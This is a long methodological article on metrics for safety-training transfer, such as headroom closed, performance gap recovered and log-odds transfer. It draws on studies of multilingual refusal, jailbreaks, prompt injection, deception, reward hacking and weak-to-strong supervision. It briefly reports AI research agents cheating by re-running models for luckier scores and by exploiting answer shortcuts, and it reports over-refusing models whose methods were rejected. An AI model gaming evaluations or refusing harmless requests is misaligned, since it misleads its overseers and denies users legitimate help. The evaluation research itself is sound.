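| English | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.5 | 53% | 72% |

Most of the spread in Qwen's R, which ranges from 31% to 431%, comes from the baselines, so it is weaker evidence against language-agnostic safety than it seems. The values for Javanese and Bulgarian are close to the highest possible. Vietnamese has the lowest R because the model failed on only about 21 of the 315 Vietnamese prompts before training. It failed on about 7 afterwards.

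Qwen's final failure rates in the four held-out languages range from 0.6% to 2.2%. The six trained languages average 1.8%, and one of them, Bengali, has a rate of 4.1%. Nothing in these results suggests that Qwen is less safe in the held-out languages, so they fit the claim.

Gemma's results suggest that its safety improvement depends on the language. Before training, Gemma failed on an average of 9.4% of prompts in the four held-out languages and 8.4% in the trained ones. These baselines are close, so they distort R much less than widely different baselines would. Gemma's average R is 56%. After training, it fails on 5.6% of prompts in the held-out languages but only 1.8% in the trained ones. The gap grew from 1.0 to 3.8 points, a difference in differences of +2.9 points when calculated from unrounded rates. If the improvement did not depend on the language, the gap should not have grown.

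In Javanese, failures fell only from about 34 to 27 out of 315. R for a single language can rest on so few responses that it needs a confidence interval. The average is more reliable because it covers all four languages, in which failures fell from about 118 to 71 out of 1,260. Zhang and colleagues describe Gemma's improvements as similar to Qwen's, which is true of their direction, but only a little over half of Gemma's gain carried over.

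Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen's overall failure rate in the held-out languages fell from 23.5% to 1.3%, and Swahili accounts for 69% of that fall. Qwen's average R is 156% with Swahili and 64% without it.

The Swahili baseline is hard to interpret because Qin and colleagues count incoherent or irrelevant responses as failures. By this measure, Qwen-3-8B failed on 94.9% of Swahili prompts before any further training. After training with their method, it still failed on 63.8%, with 6.7 points coming from unsafe responses and 57.1 from invalid text.

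Zhang and colleagues define a failure as a response that fulfills the harmful request, and a success as a refusal. A garbled answer doesn't clearly fit either definition. If their judge counted some garbled Swahili as failures, part of the 61.6-point gain could come from better Swahili rather than better safety. ACTR could encourage better Swahili because it gives no reward for invalid text. Reporting unsafe and invalid responses separately, before and after training, would show whether this contributed to the gain.

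R also does not distinguish between a model that has learned which requests are harmful and one that refuses everything in an unfamiliar language. Zhang and colleagues used the XSTest benchmark to check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests rose only from 4.4% to 6.4%, and Gemma's stayed at 4.8%.

The XSTest check was worthwhile because a low failure rate can hide over-refusal. When the researchers applied the same training to randomly chosen neurons, Qwen's failure rate across the seven languages was 1.90%, almost as low as the 1.63% with ACTR, but the model refused 52% of the safe requests. XSTest is in English, so it does not rule out blanket refusal in Swahili or Javanese.

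Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal in each language and found that it can rise sharply in languages outside the training data. In Belarusian, Olmo's failure rate on harmful prompts fell from 12.7% to 2.0%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.8% to 36.1%. Human reviewers endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked in that data set, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable. But the prompts were the same before and after training, so doubtful labels do not explain why refusals quadrupled.

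## How does normalizing against an untrained baseline change the score?

The retained share, R, can be high or low simply because the untrained baseline failed more often on one test set than on the other. Headroom closed removes this effect by comparing each gain with the largest gain that was possible on the same test set:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The score is the trained model's result, the baseline is the untrained model's result, and the optimum is the best result a model could get. A normalized score of 100% means training brought the model to the optimum, 0% means training left the result unchanged, and a negative value means training made it worse.

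The formula becomes simpler when the optimum is perfect safety. The share of safe responses is 1 − t for the trained model, 1 − b for the untrained one and 1 for a perfectly safe one, so:

headroom closed = [(1 − t) − (1 − b)] / [1 − (1 − b)] = (b − t) / b

The normalized score is the fraction of the baseline's failures that training removed. Medical researchers use the same formula for vaccine efficacy, where 90% means that vaccinated people get the disease at a tenth the rate of unvaccinated people.

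| | ID | Harder held-out set | Easier held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Trained model | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Headroom closed | 18/20 = 90% | 40/60 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |

In the running example, headroom closed is higher on the easier set than on the harder one. R gave the opposite order.

### Splitting the retained share in two

The two measures are closely related. If H stands for headroom closed, the safety gain on any test set is H × b, because H is the gain divided by the baseline failure rate. Putting this into the formula for R gives:

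R = (H_OOD × b_OOD) / (H_ID × b_ID) = (H_OOD / H_ID) × (b_OOD / b_ID)

The factor H_OOD / H_ID compares how effective the training was on the two test sets. b_OOD / b_ID compares how often the model failed on them before training, so it doesn't measure the training's effect.

| | H_OOD / H_ID | b_OOD / b_ID | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder held-out set | 67/90 = 74% | 60/20 = 3 | 222% |
| Easier held-out set | 80/90 = 89% | 5/20 = 0.25 | 22% |

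Training was about 75% as effective on the harder set as on the ID prompts, and 89% as effective on the easier set. The large difference between the two values of R comes entirely from the baselines.

In Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual refusal training, R was 55% for Olmo-3-7B and 96% for Apertus-8B. The same calculation confirms that Olmo's R was low because of the baselines. Training closed 88% of the headroom in the trained languages for Olmo and 89% for Apertus. In the held-out languages, it closed 78% for Olmo and 79% for Apertus.

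### What the percentage leaves out

Headroom closed measures what the training accomplished, and a model with a high value can still be unsafe, so a report also needs the final failure rate. On the harder set, training closed two-thirds of the headroom, but the model still fails on one prompt in five. The value also depends on where the model started. If two models both fail on 2% of prompts after training, one that started at 20% has closed 90% of its headroom, while one that started at 4% has closed only 50%.

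Negative values of headroom closed are hard to compare across test sets. If training adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate, headroom closed is −100% with a baseline of 5% but only −8% with a baseline of 60%. A negative value is still easier to interpret than a negative R. When Qin and colleagues' comparison training raised the Javanese failure rate from 19.7% to 35.9%, headroom closed was −82%, regardless of how much the training helped in other languages.

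A low baseline failure rate also makes the percentage noisy. If the easier set had 200 prompts, the untrained model would have failed on 10 of them and the trained model on 2. One more failure after training would lower the headroom closed from 80% to 70%.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used headroom closed as their main metric in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of AI agents, powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to invent training methods against ten kinds of bad behavior. Each team worked on one kind in a small open model. The untrained baseline was that model as its developer released it, so it had already learned to follow instructions.

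Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test prompts, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data. One more benchmark stayed hidden from the agents entirely.

The optimized benchmarks replace the ID test in this design, although the training data did not come from them. They differ from the hidden benchmark in that the agents kept whichever methods scored best on them.

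| Alignment failure | Headroom closed, optimized benchmarks | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
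| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against a source |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | False premises, pushback over several turns |

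Each percentage combines several benchmarks through a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven improvement. Some benchmarks measure something other than a failure rate, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The general formula still works for these because it only needs a scale with a known best score.

The top-scoring method for each kind of behavior also beat the untrained baseline on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. This is good evidence that the improvements were not limited to the optimized benchmarks, but it is little help in judging how much of the improvement transferred, because a method beats the baseline whether it closes 2% of the headroom or 90%. Chen and colleagues chart the hidden results as raw scores rather than as the share of headroom closed.

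The optimized percentages are also somewhat too high. Each is the best of many noisy results, typically 150 or more, so the winning score is probably partly luck. Of the 39 cheating attempts the researchers caught, 26 were re-runs of the same model in the hope of a better score. The hidden benchmark was not used to pick the top method, so that method's hidden score does not have this bias. Dividing the hidden percentage of headroom closed by the optimized one would therefore slightly understate the transfer.

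To suit the metric, the researchers excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored 0.9 or more out of 1, since there would be little room to improve. They also excluded those on which it scored 0.05 or less, since the model might lack the necessary ability. Each benchmark needed at least 25 samples, and the average was about 200. With only 25 samples, an untrained model that gave 22 safe responses would have three failures, so correcting one would close a third of the gap to a perfect score.

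### The same methods under an open-ended audit

Chen and colleagues also tested their methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An AI auditor invents new scenarios and converses with the model, and an AI judge rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Chen and colleagues give the average ratings for prompt injection and deception, so readers can calculate headroom closed with 1 as the optimum.

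| | Rating before | Rating after | Headroom closed, audit | Headroom closed, optimized benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.1 | 6.6/7.7 = 86% | 79% |
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8/6.5 = 28% | 82% |

The two methods look equally successful on the optimized benchmarks, but only the one for prompt injection did as well in the audit. For deception, the share of headroom closed in the audit is about a third of the share closed on the benchmarks. The rating of 5.7 has a margin of error of about 0.6, or 9 percentage points of headroom, which is far too small to explain the difference.

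These percentages are only loosely comparable. Dividing by the headroom removes the units, but one point on the judge's scale still does not correspond to a fixed number of failures. A fall from 10 to 9 may matter more or less than a fall from 2 to 1. The audited methods were also among the leading ones on the optimized benchmarks, but not necessarily the best.

For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well in the audit. Its rating of 5.4 corresponds to 32% of the headroom. A method near the bottom had a slightly positive score on the optimized benchmarks, but its audit rating of 8.1 was worse than the untrained model's, so its headroom closed was −9%.

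### Optimizing a single benchmark

To find out whether using several benchmarks had helped, Chen and colleagues had one team optimize for a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested the team's best method on three other prompt injection benchmarks. Two of these come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's AI systems.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed | Relative to the optimized benchmark |
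|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimized) | 70.9% | |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% | 98% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% | 3% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% | −17% |

The researchers conclude from the Tensor Trust results that the method had learned surface features of one benchmark rather than how to resist prompt injection. The InjecAgent result does not fit this conclusion well, because the method closed almost as much headroom there as on the benchmark it was optimized for. The method seems to have transferred to only some kinds of prompt injection.

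InjecAgent was also the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. A method that fails on Tensor Trust can therefore still do very well on the hidden test, so success on that test is weak evidence of broad protection. The main experiment partly offsets this by also requiring its agents to improve on both Tensor Trust benchmarks.

In a larger version of the experiment, which used jailbreaks, three teams each optimized for one benchmark of harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On three benchmarks that a team had not optimized for, its winning method changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

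That change is in raw points, so it can't be compared directly with the other percentages. A change of 0.03 is 5% of the headroom for a model that scored 0.4 before training, but 30% for one that scored 0.9. Unless the baselines were very high, almost none of the improvement transferred.

### Perfect safety as the ceiling

All these percentages treat a perfect score as full success, but a model can get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful prompts by refusing everything. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues set a limit on over-refusal and rejected the methods that exceeded it. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

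The same thing happened when agents trained GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, to improve on ten kinds of behavior at once. The highest-scoring attempt closed 57.8% of the headroom on self-harm and 88.3% on harassment or hate, but the researchers rejected it because the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt they accepted closed 13.3% and 32.5%.

Training can also have downsides that neither kind of test detects. Scores on a test of following detailed instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because each drop was within the margin of error. A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, while the original said "preserving".

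Perfect safety may also be out of reach. A measured ceiling replaces it with the failure rate of a real model, c:

headroom closed = (b − t) / (b − c)

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, the best data set closed 65% of the gap between that early version and a perfect score, while the finished Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Using the finished model as the ceiling instead of a perfect score raises the result from 65% to about 90% (65/72).

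Both percentages are correct. The 65% measures how close the model came to ideal behavior, and the 90% how close it came to what Anthropic's full training achieved. Neither measures transfer, because the agent had optimized its data on the same audit that produced the score, an advantage the finished model did not have.

### Performance gap recovered

The best-known metric with a measured ceiling comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). They used three models:

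1. The weak teacher is a small model, which labels the training examples and makes some mistakes.
2. The strong student is a larger model that learns from the teacher's labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model that learns from the correct labels.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

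If the teacher gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 12/20 = 60%. With a perfect score as the ceiling, it would be 12/30 = 40%.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that in the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

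The baseline in PGR is the teacher, which is a different model from the one being trained. A student with a PGR of 0 is no better than its teacher, but training may still have changed it, because it may have started out better or worse than the teacher. PGR therefore has the same form as headroom closed but does not isolate the effect of training.

### Hard test or failed transfer

For transfer, the most useful ceiling is a model trained directly on the shifted data, because the score then includes the kind of comparison that *WILDS* recommends. In the running example, this ceiling would separate how much of the trained model's 20% failure rate on the harder set is due to difficulty and how much is due to lost transfer.

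| Failure rate of a model trained on the shifted data | Headroom closed | Failures due to difficulty | Failures due to lost transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40/45 = 89% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 2% | 40/58 = 69% | 2 points | 18 points |

Suppose an untrained baseline fails on 60% of held-out prompts and a safety-trained model fails on 20%. With perfect safety as the ceiling, training has closed 67% of the headroom. That score stays the same whether the remaining failures come from a difficult test or from lost transfer. If a model trained on prompts like the held-out ones still fails on 15% of them, most of the 20% reflects the difficulty of the test, but if it fails on only 2%, most of the 20% reflects lost transfer.

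The ceiling model must have the same starting point, training method and amount of data as the model under study. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of better or worse training. If these conditions hold, the ID score is 100% by definition, because the model under study was itself trained on ID data. The held-out score alone can then measure transfer.

In Li and colleagues' check with refusal examples, the failure rate on rewritten prompts was 40.3% without the examples, 38.3% with examples in ordinary text and 8.3% with examples in rewritten form. The ordinary refusals therefore closed 2.0/32.0, or 6%, of the gap between the baseline and the measured ceiling, and 5% of the gap between the baseline and perfect safety. The choice of ceiling barely matters here because the measured ceiling is fairly close to perfect safety. Of the 38.3% failure rate that remained,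 30 points were lost transfer.

### An automated weak-to-strong study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

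The 0.97 comes from a test set that combines ID and shifted data, so it does not show how well the method worked under the shift. If the two parts counted equally, an ID score of 1.00 would mean a shifted score of 0.94. But a student can score above its ceiling, and an ID score of 1.10 would mean a shifted score of only 0.84.

The ceiling in this test is a student trained on correctly labeled in-distribution (ID) data, so PGR can be high even when a shift badly hurts performance. Suppose the error rates of the ceiling model and the student trained on weak labels both rise from 10% on ID data to 40% on shifted data. PGR is 1.00 on both datasets, although each model makes four times as many errors under the shift. The score shows only that the weak labels did no further damage. Comparing the student with a ceiling trained on the shifted data would reveal the drop in performance.

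The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to math and coding problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

| Method | PGR, math | PGR, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat preferences | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

These scores measure how well a training method transfers to new tasks, not how well a trained model transfers. The researchers retrained the teacher, student and ceiling on each task's own data, and they could also adjust the method's settings. The 0.47 therefore does not mean that a model trained on chat preferences kept about half of its ability when it moved to code.

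The ceilings in this comparison come from models trained on data for the new task, which makes the coding result easier to interpret. If judging code is hard even for a student trained on correct labels, the ceiling is lower too. On the coding task, the method recovered less than half of what was achievable, but twice as much as the best human-tuned method. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies on what the strong model can do before training, which is much less for code than for math.

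Good scores on shifted data can also come from a shortcut. Some agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a math problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher. Wen and colleagues report that such shortcuts also worked on the shifted test data for math and coding, because the same pattern held there. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

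The researchers tested one of the agents' methods at production scale by applying it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which responses people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, not 0.97. The result is in raw points with no ceiling, so it can't be converted into a PGR. Half a point would be 50% of a one-point gap but only 2.5% of a 20-point gap. The researchers suspect they did not draw out the model's own judgments well enough for the method to use, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

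### When the ratio becomes invalid

A measured ceiling can be equal to or below the baseline. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the ceiling model does worse than the baseline, the denominator is negative and the ratio can be misleading. Suppose the baseline fails on 10% of prompts, the ceiling model on 12% and the trained model on 14%. Training made the model worse, but the formula gives (10 − 14)/(10 − 12) = 200%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the cells blank.

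A negative PGR is a valid finding about the training if the ceiling is better than the baseline. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) measured PGR on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. For 11 of them, the student did worse than its weak teacher, so PGR was negative.

The score can also exceed 100%, since the trained model can do better than the ceiling model. On the easier set in the running example, a model trained on the shifted data might fail on 3% of prompts, while the ID-trained model fails on 1%. Headroom closed would then be (5 − 1)/(5 − 3) = 200%. The ceiling model probably had too little data or was poorly trained, and the ratio could not measure transfer without a better one.

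Even with a valid ceiling, a narrow gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies noise. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student had an accuracy of 0.775 with a margin of 0.009. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.421 with a margin of 0.042, almost five times as large, because PGR divides by the gap, which was only about 0.21.

PGR also changes when the teacher changes, even if the student performs the same. With a ceiling of 90%, a student that scores 80% has a PGR of 67% if its teacher scores 60%, but only 33% if its teacher scores 75%. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compared students of several weak teachers and found that the differences in PGR gave no useful insight, so it reported test accuracy instead.

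## What failure rate would count as full transfer?

A transfer score of 100% is supposed to mean that nothing was lost under the shift. To check this, we need the failure rate the trained model would have had on the held-out prompts if its training had transferred completely. A ceiling model trained on the shifted data can estimate that rate, but few studies include one. Without one, a transfer metric depends on an assumption about the rate.

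Full transfer means removing the same number of percentage points from the failure rate on both sets if the metric is R, and removing the same fraction of failures if it is the ratio H_OOD / H_ID. The harder set in the running example therefore scores 222% on R and 74% on the ratio.

### Three assumptions

The simplest assumption, that training lowers the failure rate by the same number of percentage points on every test set, can predict impossible rates. It would hold if one weakness, such as complying whenever a request is framed as fiction, caused failures on 18% of the prompts in every set, and training fixed only that weakness. The predicted failure rate would then be 60 − 18 = 42% on the harder set and 5 − 18 = −13% on the easier set. The untrained model fails on only 5% of the easier set, so no weakness can cause failures on 18% of it.

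Training might instead block each would-be failure with a fixed probability. For example, the model might learn a habit of refusing that works nine times out of ten, whatever the request. Training removed 90% of failures on the ID prompts. If it did the same elsewhere, failure rates would fall to a tenth of their original values, or 6% on the harder set and 0.5% on the easier one.

The third possibility is that training shifts a threshold on a latent scale, one that is not directly observed. Suppose each prompt pulls the model toward an unsafe response with some strength, and the model fails when that strength exceeds its threshold. Training raises the threshold by a fixed amount. Prompts just above the old threshold become safe, but those far above it still cause failures, and a harder set has more of these prompts.

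To turn this into a prediction, we need to know how the pulls are distributed. If they follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, and are equally spread out in both sets, raising the threshold changes the log-odds of failure by the same amount in both. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

On the ID prompts, the odds of failure fell from 20/80 = 0.25 to 2/98 = 0.0204, so training divided them by 12.25. The harder set starts with odds of 60/40 = 1.5. Dividing by 12.25 gives odds of 0.122, or a failure rate of 10.9%. The same calculation gives 0.43% for the easier set.

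| Assumption | Predicted rate, harder set | Predicted rate, easier set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of points | 42% | −13% (impossible) |
| Fixed blocking probability | 6% | 0.5% |
| Threshold shift (constant log-odds change) | 10.9% | 0.43% |
| Observed | 20% | 1% |

On the harder set, the observed rate is less than half of the first prediction, more than three times the second and almost twice the third. On the easier set, it is about double both possible predictions, but with 200 prompts that gap is only about one failure.

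Log-odds transfer compares the fall in log-odds on the two sets:

log-odds transfer = [L(b_OOD) − L(t_OOD)] / [L(b_ID) − L(t_ID)]

The log-odds fell by 2.51 on the ID prompts, 1.79 on the harder set and 1.65 on the easier one, so log-odds transfer is 72% on the harder set and 66% on the easier one. Comparing the headroom closed gives the opposite order, with 74% on the harder set and 89% on the easier one.

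Log-odds never predict a failure rate below 0% or above 100%, but they are very sensitive when failure counts are small. If the easier set had 200 prompts, one more failure after training would lower log-odds transfer from 66% to 49%. If the trained model never fails, its log-odds are minus infinity. Analysts often add half a failure to each count to avoid this, but the result then depends partly on the amount they add.

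### What the threshold model leaves open

The 10.9% prediction also depends on the pulls being equally spread out in the two sets. If they vary more widely in the held-out set, fewer prompts lie close to the threshold, and the same shift in the threshold changes the log-odds less. A spread 1.4 times as wide in the held-out set would be enough to explain the observed 20%. Log-odds transfer would then be 72%, even though training had raised the threshold just as far on the held-out prompts as on the ID prompts.

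The predicted rate also depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, the predicted rate on the harder set is 16.9%, much closer to the observed 20%. The transfer ratio is then 90% on the harder set and 56% on the easier one. The logistic and normal curves are very similar near the middle and differ mostly in their tails, where a well-trained model's few remaining failures are. Results from two test sets can hardly show which curve is right.

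### The same dispute in medicine

Doctors face this problem when they use a trial to predict a drug's effect on a patient whose risk differs from the participants'. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a treatment for high blood pressure that reduces the risk of stroke.

| | Lower-risk patients | Higher-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke within five years, untreated | 1.5% | 20% |
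| Stroke within five years, treated | 0.9% | 12% |
| Risk difference | −0.006 | −0.080 |
| Number needed to treat | 167 | 13 |
| Risk ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Odds ratio | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The risk difference is how much the drug changes the probability of a stroke, and the number needed to treat is how many patients must take the drug to prevent one stroke. By these measures, the drug is about 13 times as effective in the higher-risk group. The risk ratio is the stroke rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, and by this measure the drug works equally well in both groups.

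If researchers had tested only the lower-risk group, they could have predicted the treated rate in the higher-risk group by assuming a constant effect. A constant risk difference gives 19.4%, a constant risk ratio 12% and a constant odds ratio about 13%. The actual rate was 12%. This is strong evidence against a constant risk difference, but the other two predictions are too close to tell apart without knowing the margins of error.

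Colnet and colleagues prove that for each of these measures, one can construct a process in which the measure separates the treatment's effect from the patient's baseline risk. So whether a measure is suitable depends on how the treatment works.

Their main example of such a process is Russian roulette. A player has a 1 in 6 chance of being shot, but over the following month, people can also die of other causes. If b is the risk of dying without playing, the total risk for a player is:

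b + (1 − b)/6

The game can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so it adds fewer percentage points to the death rate when the baseline death rate is higher. It adds 16.7 points to a baseline of 0% but only 6.7 points to a baseline of 60%. The survival ratio, which is the survival rate with the game divided by the rate without it, is 5/6 in both cases.

A protective treatment, by contrast, can only save people who would otherwise have died. If it saves each of them with the same probability, the risk ratio is constant. That probability corresponds to the fixed blocking probability in the running example.

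Colnet and colleagues also have a result that favors the risk difference. A measure is "collapsible" if the effect in a whole population is a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. Among collapsible measures, only the risk difference can keep the treatment effect separate from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. For binary outcomes, this holds only when the baseline leaves enough room for the effect. An 18-point reduction is impossible on the easier set, for example, because the baseline there is 5%. The result also doesn't apply to Russian roulette, where the effect in points depends on the baseline. It therefore gives no reason to expect safety training to remove the same number of points everywhere.

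Odds ratios are not collapsible, which matters for benchmarks that mix several kinds of prompts. In an invented trial from Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men separately, but 0.26 for everyone together. Log-odds transfer has the same problem. Suppose half the prompts in a held-out benchmark are like the ID set and half are like the harder set, and both halves match the threshold prediction exactly. Failures fall from 20% to 2% in the first half and from 60% to 10.9% in the second. The combined rate falls from 40% to 6.5%, so log-odds transfer is 91% for the whole benchmark, even though it is 100% in each half.

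### Counting failures or successes

A result can also look different depending on whether the ratio uses failures or safe responses.

| After training ÷ before training | ID | Harder held-out set | Easier held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 2/20 = 0.10 | 20/60 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Safe rates | 98/80 = 1.23 | 80/40 = 2.00 | 99/95 = 1.04 |

Training worked least well on the harder set if we count failures, a third of which remained, but best there if we count safe responses, which doubled. If full transfer meant multiplying the safe rate by 1.225, as training did on the ID prompts, the predicted safe rate would be 49% on the harder set and 116% on the easier one. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes that analysts have to impose limits to keep such ratios from producing impossible rates. Log-odds transfer is the same whichever outcome we count, because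 swapping failures and safe responses only changes the sign of the log-odds.

In 1958, the Canadian physician and statistician Mindel Sheps proposed a rule for choosing between the two ratios. The comparison should count the people who suffer the outcome if a treatment reduces the risk, and the people who escape it if the treatment increases the risk. In both cases, the denominator contains only people the treatment could have affected. According to *Mindel C. Sheps (2022)*, researchers in fields from entomology to computer science later arrived at the same idea independently.

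In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) show how much the choice between a risk ratio and a survival ratio can matter. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a constant risk ratio predicts a 3.2% risk after vaccination. A constant survival ratio of 0.999973, based on the same finding, predicts a risk of about 1.003%. A doctor might advise against the vaccine on the first estimate but not the second.

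Safety training usually lowers the failure rate, so Sheps's rule favors counting failures, as the headroom-closed metric does. When training makes a model less safe, the rule favors counting safe responses. In Qin and colleagues' Javanese results, for example, training lowered the safe rate from 80.3% to 64.1%, a loss of about a fifth of the safe responses.

The share of safe responses lost is also easier to compare across test sets than a negative value of headroom closed. A 5-point rise in the failure rate removes about 5% of a model's safe responses if the rate starts at 5%, but 12.5% if it starts at 60%, because fewer responses were safe to begin with.

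Sheps's rule does not guarantee a constant ratio, but Huitfeldt and colleagues use penicillin to illustrate conditions that do. Penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose infection is caused by susceptible bacteria. The risk ratio is the same in two groups if such infections are equally common in both, if the bacteria's susceptibility is unrelated to whatever else protects the patient from rheumatic fever, and if penicillin never causes the disease.

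For safety training, the equivalent conditions are:

- Prompts on which training can prevent a failure are equally common in both sets.
- Whether training can prevent a failure is unrelated to whether the untrained model would have failed.
- Training never turns a safe response into an unsafe one.

The second condition is doubtful for adversarial prompts. Whatever makes an attack work well on the untrained model may also make it hard to train against. The threshold model behaves this way, predicting that with full transfer, training removes 90% of failures on the ID prompts but only 82% on the harder set.

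Huitfeldt and colleagues also argue that no such condition can make the odds ratio constant. If two groups differ only in baseline risk, equal shares of "responsive" individuals do not give equal odds ratios unless the treatment has no effect. They warn against generalizing too far from this. The threshold model is consistent with their argument because its constant odds ratio comes from the shape and spread of the pulls, not from equal shares of responsive prompts.

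### What evidence could choose between them

Researchers could test the three assumptions using only ID prompts, where incomplete transfer can't affect the results. They could group these prompts by how often the untrained model fails on them, then see which measure of improvement is constant across the groups. This would be a better test than comparing the three predictions with results from several held-out sets that have different baselines. If none of the predictions fit those results, all three assumptions could be wrong, or transfer could have been incomplete.

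Suppose the groups have baseline failure rates of 5%, 20% and 60%, and the 20% group falls to 2% after training. A fall to about 6% in the 60% group would fit a fixed blocking probability better, while a fall to about 11% would fit a threshold shift better. A few hundred prompts in that group could help show which fits. In the 5% group, the predicted rates are 0.5% and 0.43%, and distinguishing them would take tens of thousands of prompts.

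Evaluators should have the untrained model answer each prompt several times, then use one batch of answers to group the prompts by failure rate and a separate batch to measure each group's baseline. If they used the same answers for both, prompts that the model failed by chance would end up in the high-failure group, and its results on them would seem to improve even without training.

One condition for a constant risk ratio is that training never makes a safe response unsafe. Researchers can check this directly by giving the same prompts to the untrained and trained models. Clinical trials don't allow the equivalent check, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

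Medical researchers have to compare many trials instead. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) examined 64,929 meta-analyses, each combining studies of the same medical question, and estimated the share of variation between studies that chance did not explain. This share was noticeably larger for risk differences than for risk ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably smaller in only 10% to 15%. Odds ratios gave much the same result as risk ratios.

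This suggests that medical treatments rarely remove a fixed number of points, but it doesn't show which ratio is better. Zhao and colleagues call it only supporting evidence, because their estimates of variation are very uncertain when a meta-analysis contains few studies. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form? (2020)* develops tests for a related assumption in economics, checking whether a difference-in-differences comparison depends on using a quantity itself or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm.

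#### Evidence from language models

The evidence from language models is indirect. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that is commonly used for school exams:

log-odds of a safe response = a × (θ − d)

Here θ is the language model's position on a latent scale, d is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with different positions. If training raised θ by a fixed amount, the log-odds would change equally on every prompt only if all prompts had the same a. Within each of the eight benchmarks, the fitted values of a varied about tenfold, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were equal.

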